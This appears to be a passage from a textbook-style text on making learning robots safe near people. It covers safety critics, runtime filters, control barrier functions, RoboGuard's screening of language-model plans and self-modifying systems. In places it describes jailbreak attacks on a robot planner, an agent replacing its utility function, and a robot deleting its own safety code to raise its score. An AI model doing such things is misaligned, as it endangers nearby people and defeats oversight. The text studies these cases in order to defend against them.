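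A safety critic is a second neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first had a robot practise where failures did little harm, and the critic learned from each fall or dropped object. The robot then learned a new task while the algorithm removed every action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the arm at the bench could still choose a slow reach with an estimated risk of 0.2%, but not a fast swing with an estimated risk of 8%.

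The critic's estimate *Q* for action *a* in state *s* follows the rule

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *s* is a failure; otherwise γ × the average of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The rule passes the risk of a failure back to the actions that led to it, so an action can count as dangerous several steps before anything goes wrong. The choice of training data matters too. Early in training the policy is reckless, and even a careful action may have a reckless one after it. A critic that learned from all this data would rate careful actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained it on episodes in which the critic was already blocking risky actions.

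In tests on navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a five-fingered hand, the method led to substantially fewer falls and drops during new learning than standard methods and earlier safe ones. The robots also learned faster. This early result showed that a robot could apply what it had learned about avoiding failures in one task to another. But the critic has to learn from failures, and it may misjudge a situation unlike any in its first phase of training. Discounting also makes the critic underestimate the risk of later failures. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen 50 steps later gets an estimated risk of 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so a 1% threshold would allow the action.

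Seldonian algorithms reject a new policy unless it passes a safety test. The algorithm splits its data in two and uses one part to choose a candidate policy. From the other part, it calculates an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the harm the candidate would cause. If that is within the permitted limit, the algorithm releases the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution, and the robot keeps its old policy.

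To show with 95% confidence that a new policy causes contact in at most 1% of episodes, 299 independent test episodes without a contact are enough, because a policy with a 1% contact rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). A person has to be near the robot during those episodes, unless the algorithm can estimate the new policy's contact rate from recordings of the old one, which works only if the old policy sometimes took similar actions. The 5% risk of approving an unsafe policy applies to each release. Over 20 releases, if the errors are independent and each is as likely as the method permits, the chance of approving at least one unsafe policy is 64%.

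Bharadhwaj (2021) notes in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* that safe-learning methods without extra assumptions typically satisfy their constraints only at convergence or still allow some failures during training. An engineer who needs assurance that no failures will occur has to get it from outside the learner.

### SafeVLA: household tasks in simulation

Zhang and colleagues used a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They put it in simulated homes with hazards such as tight corners, fragile objects and hot stoves, and counted every violation equally. The model had first learned by imitating expert runs. They compared their method with further training on task reward alone, and with training on task reward minus a fixed penalty for violations. Each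 cell gives the success rate, then the average number of violations per episode.

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43%, 13.5 | 86%, 10.3 | 14%, 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82%, 12.4 | 91%, 7.1 | 61%, 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 75%, 4.8 | 92%, 7.5 | 45%, 18.2 |
| Lagrangian update | 87%, 1.9 | 93%, 0.4 | 64%, 8.1 |

The fixed penalty reduced success on two tasks and did not reduce violations on the third. A badly chosen penalty could explain these results, so the team tried several other values. None that met the cost limit matched the Lagrangian method's success rate.

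The headline 83.58% cut in violations, compared with task reward alone, comes from adding up the three tasks, so fetching dominates it. Zhang and colleagues set each task's violation budget at 20% of the task-reward policy's violations. For fetching, the budget was about 8.7 violations, and the trained robot averaged 8.1, nearly the full amount.

The benefit also depended on what the robot had encountered in training. When the team trained it in single rooms without the special hazards, violations in the object search rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per episode. Changing colours, lighting and materials together raised them to 3.2, above the budget of 2.32. In the fetching task, changing only the colours raised average violations to 15.3. But the constrained robot stayed fairly careful when given impossible tasks, averaging 2.2 violations, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained on task reward alone.

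None of the hazards was a person, and bumping a door counted the same as knocking a knife off a table. Zhang and colleagues accept that real use would require weighting violations by severity. They also ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles, but they give no violation counts.

Later work has improved on these figures but has not eliminated the violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a critic to estimate which states the robot can still avoid danger from. It trains for reward in those states and only for recovery near unsafe ones, so the learner no longer constantly balances the two. On average over five sets of tests, its safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

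### CBF-RL: training with a filter on the Unitree G1

Yang and colleagues trained a robot in simulation with a safety filter, which used a method called a control barrier function to correct any command that would have moved the robot towards an obstacle too fast. They also penalised the learner for each correction, more heavily for larger ones, so it could learn from near misses without waiting for rare collisions.

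The first test of the idea used a simulated disc that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on during test | Filter off during test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected the policy's mistakes, so training did little to teach the policy to avoid them. An engineer who removes a filter after training, perhaps because it seems unnecessary, could make the robot far more dangerous.

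With the filter off, the gap between the combined method and the penalty alone could be due to chance. Adding random disturbances to the motion widened the gap, with the combined method at 91.7% and the penalty alone at 87.6%. The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when it prevented the violations that the other learners had to make.

The team then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles when its commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high, where the robot caught its feet when running an ordinary policy. The team demonstrated these behaviors but gave no count of trials or collisions. They also modeled each obstacle as an upright cylinder, which poorly represents a person reaching out an arm.

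Yang and colleagues found that switching off the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 runs. That is a reason to keep it on near people, although they conclude that a policy trained this way can work safely without it. They leave it out because noisy sensors make a filter hard to run on a real humanoid, but this is a reason to improve the sensing or keep people away from the robot.

### Who is exposed to the mistakes

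A robot training in simulation can't hurt anyone, but it can hurt the first people it meets afterwards in situations the simulator got wrong. Human movement is the hardest part to simulate, so errors are most likely around people. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model, a network that predicts video of an action's results, and trains the robot on the safety penalties it predicts. This avoids dangerous trials on the real robot, but the robot receives no penalty for a contact that the world model fails to predict.

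When a robot learns from demonstrations, the person mainly at risk is the demonstrator, who controls the robot and can stop. The robot doesn't act on its own until someone switches on the learned policy, and then the people around it are exposed to its first mistakes. Good demonstrations contain few near misses, so the robot learns little from them about how to recover from one. The imitation-only row in the SafeVLA table lists 10 to 14 violations per episode, so a robot may learn little about safety from expert runs.

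Learning on a real robot puts everyone within reach at risk, including the technician who puts the parts back after each failed attempt. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that real attempts often need human supervision and resets, and that a failure can leave the robot unable to continue. Each manual reset brings a person into the cell, as maintenance did in many of the deaths that Layne counted. A real robot should therefore explore in a closed cell at low speed, and its power should be off before anyone enters.

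The bench arm should learn in simulation first, then practise in an empty cell, and only then work beside a person. If it must keep adapting there, every experiment involves the worker, so it should vary only things that cannot hurt her within the fixed speed and force limits, such as the timing of a hand-over.

### Telling an average from a prohibition

A developer may report that a robot "satisfies its safety constraint", and an assessor should ask for the constraint in writing. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three forms, here without discounting:

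- Average: E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *b*
- Probabilistic: P(Σ *c*ₜ > η) ≤ ε
- At every step: *c*ₜ ≤ ε

In the second form, P is the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold η. Only the third form, with ε set to zero for forbidden contact, is a prohibition. Very different behaviour can produce the same average. Ten brief bumps spread over 1,000 episodes give 0.01 contacts per episode, and so do ten hits on the worker in one episode and none in the rest.

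The assessor therefore needs the number of episodes, how many contained any violation, and the worst violation. Even after 1,000 episodes without a contact, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which is three a day at the bench. Bharadhwaj proposes that human auditors mark each stretch of a robot's behaviour as acceptable or not, and that the robot come with a sheet giving the acceptable share for each task. This would help a buyer choose tasks, but a share of 0.87 is again an average and does not show whether the rest of the behaviour was clumsy or dangerous.

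Costs can also fall because the robot stops before finishing its task. In an example from *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to find an apple. The ordinary policy failed at a cost of 23. A method that checked only the next few movements had the lowest cost, 3, but it ended the episode early, so someone would have to attempt the task again. The team's own method reached the apple at a cost of 11. Researchers should therefore report success, violations and episode length together.

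Even perfect test results show only what the policy did in those tests. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning alone usually treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour still depends on the model's probabilistic output. An assessor can check whether a safety limit holds regardless of the policy by replacing the learned policy with a program that commands the forbidden motion, such as driving the gripper at full speed towards a dummy at the bench. The arm will slow or stop if the limit is enforced outside the policy, but it will hit the dummy if the limit exists only in what the policy has learned.

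## Checking every command with a fixed safety filter

A safety filter can provide the outside limit that an arm needs to pass the test with the dummy. It receives each command the policy proposes, along with measurements of the robot and the people nearby, then sends the command to the motors unchanged, modifies it or replaces it. The filter is a short program that learning never alters, even if the policy is a huge neural network that changes every day.

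Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, say that the command the filter sends to the motors must keep the machine safe and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the one proposed. Their best-known example is Auto GCAS, which guards a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

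*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned policy provides the capability, but its commands reach the machine only while the filter's checks succeed.

### How fast a robot may approach a person

Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.3 m from people. The filter must keep the robot in states from which it can still stop before it gets that close. A filter that checked only the present distance would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

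Let the robot be 1.0 m from a person and able to brake at 2 m/s². It has 0.7 m in which to stop, and stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2 × 2) metres. If the person stands still and the robot reacts at once,

*v*²/4 ≤ 0.7, so *v* ≤ √2.8 = 1.67 m/s.

Now let the person walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, and let the robot react after 0.2 seconds. The robot travels 0.2*v* before it starts to brake and *v*²/4 while braking. The whole stop lasts 0.2 + *v*/2 seconds, in which the person covers 0.32 + 0.8*v* metres. Together these distances must fit into the same 0.7 m:

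0.25*v*² + *v* + 0.32 ≤ 0.7, so *v* ≤ 0.35 m/s.

| | Robot reacts at once | Robot reacts after 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person stands still | 1.67 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| Person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.35 m/s |

After the robot has stopped, the person can still walk closer to it than 0.3 m. The calculation guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by then, which is enough if the robot is harmless at rest.

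### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the learned policy with a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module switches control of the motors between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

For the wheeled robot, the trusted controller can simply brake as hard as possible. In one common version, the decision module repeats four steps, here every 0.1 seconds:

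1. Predict the robot's position and speed if it carries out the policy's command.
2. Simulate full braking from that predicted state.
3. If the simulated robot stops at least 0.3 m from the person, pass the policy's command.
4. Otherwise, brake.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.6 m/s, 1.0 m from a person who stands still, and the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the robot would be moving at 1.7 m/s with 0.535 m left, but it would need 0.72 m to stop, so the module brakes instead. If the robot were moving at 1.0 m/s, the module would allow the same command, because the robot would then need 0.30 m to stop and have 0.595 m left.

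Braking in step 4 always works if the model is right, because the previous round of checks showed that the robot can stop from where it is now. Engineers can also calculate the safe states in advance and have the module look them up, which takes less computation while the robot is running. For complex robots that calculation may be intractable, in which case the module has to simulate, and the simulation's errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

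A single simulated path is not enough when other things move unpredictably. The system in the driving study therefore calculates the whole region that the vehicle could reach, and switches controllers if this region overlaps an obstacle or the region that another vehicle could reach.

Designers must also decide when the policy gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That would make a robot useless after its first encounter with a person. If the policy regains control as soon as the danger passes, the module may switch back and forth many times a second, jerking the robot and wearing out its motors. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control only once the robot is both safe and stable.

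### Shields computed from a rule

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of actions, such as "once the gripper has closed on a part, it stays closed until the part is over the tray". Temporal logic is a notation for these rules, with operators such as *always* and *at the next step*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how to turn such a rule into a filter, called a shield, that blocks any action that could lead to a violation.

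The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learner decides when to open the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds each time it opens or closes. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second.

To compute the shield, a program combines the rule with this rough model of the tank and lists every situation that can arise, 602 in this case. It marks the situations that break the rule. Then it marks any situation where, for some possible behavior of the water, every available action leads to a marked situation, and it repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that lead to unmarked situations.

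The resulting shield blocks any command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres because, once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none out. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the learner at least one action, and that it blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation. Designers don't have to program the rule into the learner, or the link between energy use and water level into the shield. But the proof covers only tanks that behave as the model describes. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres could reach 102. The program counts any such departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing after that.

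The list of situations also grows quickly as they are described in more detail. Ten positions for each of an arm's six joints make a million combinations, not counting speeds or people. Shields are therefore better suited to choosing among a few distinct actions than to controlling motors continuously.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter can only pass a command or replace it. A control barrier function allows the filter to change a command by no more than necessary. It is a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive where the robot can still stop in time, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the wheeled robot and a person who stands still, rearranging the stopping condition gives

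*h* = 4(*d* − 0.3) − *v*²,

where *d* is the distance to the person. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The filter accepts a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin *h* may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If it starts at *h*₀, it cannot fall below *h*₀e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

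In the example, *d* falls at the rate *v*, and the command *u* is an acceleration. So d*h*/d*t* = −4*v* − 2*vu*, and the condition becomes

*u* ≤ α*h*/(2*v*) − 2.

At 1.0 m and 1.0 m/s, *h* = 2.8 − 1 = 1.8. With α = 2 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is −0.2 m/s², so the robot must slow down gently. The filter replaces a policy command of +1 with −0.2 but passes a command of −0.5 unchanged. With α = 4, the robot could still accelerate at up to 1.6 m/s², but it would have to brake harder later. At the boundary, where *h* = 0, the limit is full braking, −2 m/s², for any value of α.

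An arm has several motors, so *u* is a list of numbers, and there may be several limits, each with its own *h*. At every step the filter solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*policy‖² subject to d*h*ᵢ/d*t* ≥ −αᵢ*h*ᵢ for every limit *i*, with *u* within the motors' range.

For the usual models of robot motion, each limit divides the possible commands into a permitted side and a forbidden side. The solver finds the permitted command nearest to the policy's. This problem is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second.

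Here, the rate of change of *h* must contain the acceleration *u*, so that the filter has something to adjust. The obvious choice, *h* = *d* − 0.3, does not work because its rate of change is −*v*. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with an object that has unlimited thrust. Before using a minimum distance from a standard in such a filter, an engineer must turn it into a condition that includes the robot's speed and brakes.

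### Why the proof does not depend on the policy

In all three designs, the safety argument applies to any command that reaches the filter, even a random or malicious one, because it depends on the robot, the person and the filter, not on how the policy chose the command. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that checking the filter gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the policy changes. This is especially useful for an arm that keeps adapting, because the proof still holds after months of further learning. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should increase confidence in a machine but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in its policy.

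The policy can still invalidate the proof without changing the filter, by changing something the proof assumes. A robot that learns to carry heavier loads may brake at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, and one that learns to hold a large part high may block its own camera. As with stopping times, engineers should base the filter's limits on the worst case that the robot's fixed limits allow. The policy must also be unable to write to the filter's code and settings, which the next section covers.

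### What the proof takes for granted

The distance *d* comes from sensors. If they miss a person, the filter calculates the limit for an empty room and passes a command to go at full speed. The filter therefore cannot correct a learned detector's misses. It can detect some other faults. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component keeps sending a regular signal and that its readings are plausible.

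The right response to such a fault depends on the machine. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly the jet into the ground and there is normally a pilot to take over. A robot near people should instead stop, in keeping with positive control.

The proof also needs a correct model of how the robot and the person move. The limit of 0.35 m/s assumes a walking person. If the person instead reaches out at 2 m/s, the speed that ISO 13855 assumes for hands, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.24 m/s. Engineers can add an unknown disturbance of limited size to the model and require the proof to hold for every disturbance up to that size. This makes the set of safe states smaller and the robot slower. Someone who trips and falls towards the robot may still cause a larger disturbance than the engineers allowed for.

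Worn brakes have worse effects. If they provide a deceleration of 1 m/s² instead of 2, a robot that the filter allowed to travel at 1.67 m/s needs 1.4 m to stop. It would hit a person standing 1.0 m away at about 0.9 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed. If the engineers had allowed for worn brakes, the speed limit with a walking person would have been 0.20 m/s.

Finally, the filter works only if a safe command exists. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.32 m in the robot's reaction time, so even a very slow robot must detect her when she is at least 0.62 m away. If she steps out from behind a cabinet 0.5 m away, no command can satisfy the limit. Engineers can slow the robot near blind corners or move the cabinet.

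Designers must also specify what the filter does when no safe action exists. In *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022), the program replaced a learner's unsafe actions with random safe ones, and picked any action at random if none were safe. That was acceptable in the video games they used, but near a person a random action might make the robot speed up. Braking as hard as possible would at least reduce the force of the impact.

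### When two limits conflict

A robot can sometimes meet each of several limits separately but not all of them at once. Suppose the wheeled robot is carrying a tall box and will tip over if it brakes harder than 1.5 m/s², but at the boundary of the person limit it must brake at 2 m/s². No command meets both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution and the filter has no command to send.

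Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) developed tests for this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For machines with linear equations of motion, engineers can calculate in advance the states in which a solution exists. They can also identify conflicts that no choice of α will remove, at least for linear limits. A robot arm's equations are not linear, so these results apply to it only approximately, if at all.

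It is usually best to remove the conflict beforehand. If engineers calculate the person limit assuming braking at 1.5 m/s², the permitted speed at 1.0 m from a stationary person drops from 1.67 to 1.45 m/s, and the robot never needs to brake hard enough to tip.

When limits still conflict, designers can rank them. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A modular system with separate safeguards avoids the ground first and may cross the airspace boundary. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. Designers can also let the solver break a limit in exchange for a penalty. This turns a hard constraint into a soft one, so they should reserve it for limits that protect the robot or its cargo.

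It also helps to write limits that a stationary robot always satisfies, such as requiring it to be still whenever someone is within 0.3 m. If it instead had to keep 0.3 m from everyone, and two people approached from opposite sides, moving away from one would mean moving towards the other. Stopping is suitable for a wheeled base or a fixed arm, but not for a humanoid that may fall or an arm that has trapped someone's fingers.

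A filter can also keep a robot within its limits but stop it from making any progress. If the bench arm's policy keeps pushing towards a part behind the worker's hand, and the filter keeps cancelling the motion, the arm will hover in front of her hand. She may then be tempted to switch the filter off. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with cases in which the filtered machine circles endlessly or drifts away.

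### What a policy learns behind a filter

In the disc experiment of the previous section, a policy trained behind a filter without penalties did badly once the filter was off. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that this dependence can arise from what the learner records about an unsafe action it proposed when a shield replaces that action with a safe one.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learner may credit the unsafe action with the reward that the safe one earned. The learner then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, and the best policy may include unsafe actions. If the learner records a punishment for the unsafe action instead, it learns that the action was bad without anyone getting hurt. Even then, Alshiekh and colleagues say, the final policy is not guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions. They conclude that in both cases the shield must stay on after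 training.

A shield can also give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The learner then never proposes an unsafe action, but it gains no experience of what makes one unsafe. A shield that corrects actions after the learner chooses them has the advantage that engineers can add it to an already trained policy.

Filtering can speed up learning because the learner spends no time on disastrous actions. Nikonova and colleagues tested this in five simple games, including one in which a character crosses a road. Learners improved faster when a rule overrode their unsafe actions. In the road game, deducting points for collisions did not improve the learner's performance. The team also compared checking every action with checking only the random actions the learner tries while exploring, and noted that the second option does not protect against unsafe choices based on what the learner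 has learned.

Phan and colleagues use the filter's interventions to retrain the neural controller while it operates, so that the controller should need correcting less often. Their system hands control back to it after the danger has passed. They applied the system to a simulated rover moving among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining changes the policy in use, so each change needs the checks described in a later section.

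Engineers should record every filter intervention, even if they never use the records for training. A policy that learns to drive at people and let the filter brake may injure no one while the filter works. A rising number of interventions would reveal this behavior before the filter fails.

### How often a filter steps in

A test should report needless interventions as well as violations, because a filter that never let the robot move would have no violations. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often the filter acts, how much it changes the command and how close the machine is to its limit when the filter acts. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how often the barrier condition holds and how quickly the robot's hardware interlocks respond.

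The developers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about needless interventions that they ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. To learn when an intervention is needless, they had pilots dive at the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. They concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

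Learned filters have so far made this trade-off worse. In the stopping monitor for the G1 humanoid, a neural network replaces the Simplex decision module. It would have stopped the real robot needlessly in almost a third of safe states, and it still missed some unsafe ones. The safety critic that blocks actions above a risk threshold is also learned. Such filters can cover situations for which nobody can write down *h*, but their boundary is an estimate, so the proof no longer holds.

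Learning is easier to justify in the part of the filter that generates escape manoeuvres. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), an unverified controller, which may be a neural network, generates a backup manoeuvre at each step. A fixed program accepts the manoeuvre only if it is safe from start to finish. If the check fails, the machine follows the last backup that passed. In simulations of groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. A bad backup reduces the machine's performance somewhat, but safety depends only on the fixed check and the model it uses.

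### RoboGuard: filtering a language model's plans

Some robots use a large language model to turn a request into a plan, such as going to a room and inspecting an object. A barrier function can limit the robot's speed on the way, but it contains no rule about blocking a fire exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a filter for whole plans.

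RoboGuard starts from general rules in English. In the tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. A second language model, which never receives the user's request, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific conditions in temporal logic. For example, when the robot's camera adds a person to the map, the model writes a condition that forbids driving into that person. Ordinary software then checks the proposed plan step by step. If the plan meets every condition, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that does.

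The team tested requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person or knocking a shelf onto one. When they asked for the behaviour directly in simulation, the planner complied 1.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it. When they tried to defeat the planner's own safety training, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. In the two hardest settings, the share with RoboGuard on was 3.8% and 5.2%, higher than the "below 3%" stated in the paper's summary. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks.

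The team also ran RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. In the harder of two tests, the robot carried out all the harmful plans without RoboGuard and none with it. It still completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running. The test had only 35 harmful requests, so even if they were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. With only ten safe tasks, RoboGuard could needlessly block up to 26% of safe requests at the same confidence level.

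Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always meets the conditions the second model wrote. The failures occurred when that model wrote the wrong conditions, for instance because it did not treat a hammer as a possible weapon. When the team stopped it from reasoning step by step, failures in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The team used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the conditions, so both steps could miss the same dangers.

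RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. Its conditions refer to places and actions rather than braking distances, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on how the robot moves. A robot that uses RoboGuard therefore still needs a filter on its motor commands.

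## Keeping safety limits out of reach of a system that rewrites itself

A safety filter protects people only as long as the robot's learning does not change the filter. On a robot arm that rewrites its own software, the program that speeds up hand-overs may also be able to edit the filter's code, its settings or the sensor software the filter depends on. Researchers have studied systems that have no incentive to make harmful changes, and systems that make only changes they can prove beneficial. For a robot near people, it is safer to keep the limits where the robot cannot modify them.

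### What a rewrite can change

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after delivery, divides such a robot into five parts: its policy, perception, memory, workflow (how it splits a task into steps) and body (the calibration, sensors and motors that its software tracks). An update can change any of these, and a slower process can change the updating method itself. A self-rewriting arm might also change its reward and its safety limits.

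| What changes | Example at the bench | Effect on the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Training on heavier parts alters how the arm moves near people | The arm no longer slows down unless the filter makes it |
| Planner code | A rewrite drops a step to save time | The arm picks up a blade without covering it |
| Reward | A new formula counts deliveries and ignores contacts | Later training favours fast motions that hit people |
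| Memory | A clean-up deletes the note that a part is sharp | The rule about sharp parts no longer applies to that part |
| Perception | A retrained detector labels a crouching worker as a trolley | The rule to stop for people does not trigger |
| Body model | The stored braking strength is too high | The filter permits speeds at which the arm cannot stop in time |
| Learning method | A new method discards old examples that include people | Careful behaviour fades over later updates |
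| The limits | The program raises the stored maximum speed | The filter enforces the wrong limit |

A change to perception is easy to overlook, because the rule and the code that enforces it stay the same. Suppose the rule is

if *D*(image) = person and distance < 0.5 m, then stop,

where *D* is the learned detector. Retraining changes *D*, and with it the situations in which the arm stops. An overall accuracy score may hide the loss. If crouching people appear in 0.5% of the test images, and the new detector misses 10% of them instead of 1%, its overall accuracy drops by only 0.045 percentage points. A slight improvement in recognising metal parts would more than make up for that.

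Engineers can give the policy the retrained detector and keep a frozen copy of the old one to trigger the safety stop. A light curtain is better still, because it has no learned detector to retrain.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards largely overlook changes to the body model, although the filter's calculations depend on the robot's brakes and load.

### Agents that keep their goals

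The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would protect its own goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. If so, a robot whose goals include not hurting people would have no reason to drop that goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues stated this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases where it fails.

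In their model, the agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world, and the policy or goal it will use at the next step. A goal is a utility function *u*, which scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent makes the choice with the highest expected value of

*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …,

where γ is the discount factor.

In one of their examples, an agent that earns reward for playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the sum.

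The bench arm could face the same choice. In this invented example, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the arm's work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, so keeping its goal is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. If the arm switches to a goal that always returns 1, it stops delivering parts because it no longer has a reason to.

| How the agent scores the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
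| By whatever goal it will have then | 8 | 10 | Replaces it |
| By its present goal, assuming its behaviour will not change | 8 | 8 | May replace it by accident |
| By its present goal, predicting that its behaviour will change | 8 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent calculates as in the last row. They warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build an agent that calculates incorrectly. For agents that calculate correctly, they prove that every optimal policy essentially leaves itself unmodified. Earlier work had shown only that at least one optimal policy does so, but the agent might follow a different one.

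Designers could instead penalise every self-modification, but that would also discourage useful ones, such as a rewrite that makes the same behaviour faster to compute.

The result has limited use for the arm at the bench because it protects the goal but not limits outside it. If the arm's goal counts only delivered parts, deleting the code that slows it near people leaves the goal intact and raises the score, so the agent in the last row would delete that code. The agent would also preserve a penalty even if it was badly chosen.

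The proof also assumes that self-modification does not affect what the agent perceives, so it does not cover the retrained detector. It applies only to agents that calculate the best choice exactly. A neural network trained on rewards may not evaluate its future in any of these three ways, and nobody can tell from its weights which one it comes closest to. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a fixed algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour, does not count as self-modification in this model.

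### Proving that a change is beneficial

According to Everitt and colleagues, the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

Such proofs are rarely available for a robot. They must start from axioms describing the machine and its surroundings, and nobody has axioms for a worker who may reach in, turn away or trip. If engineers use a simplified model of the worker, the proof covers only the model. Retraining can also change millions of numbers in a neural network at once, and engineers normally test the network to find out whether the changes helped. A robot that required proofs would reject nearly every useful update.

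A change can be provably beneficial by the system's own measure and still be unsafe. If a robot arm is scored only on deliveries, removing the rule that slows it near a worker is one of the easier changes to prove beneficial.

Another difficulty arises when a rewrite replaces the part of the program that checks proofs. Suppose the new version will take any action that it proves safe, using the same logic as the old version. To approve the new version in advance, the old one must prove the following statement for every action:

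If the logic proves that this action is safe, then the action is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent logic of this kind can prove the statement only for actions it can already prove safe. If it could prove the statement for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including a blow to the worker's head. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The old version can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

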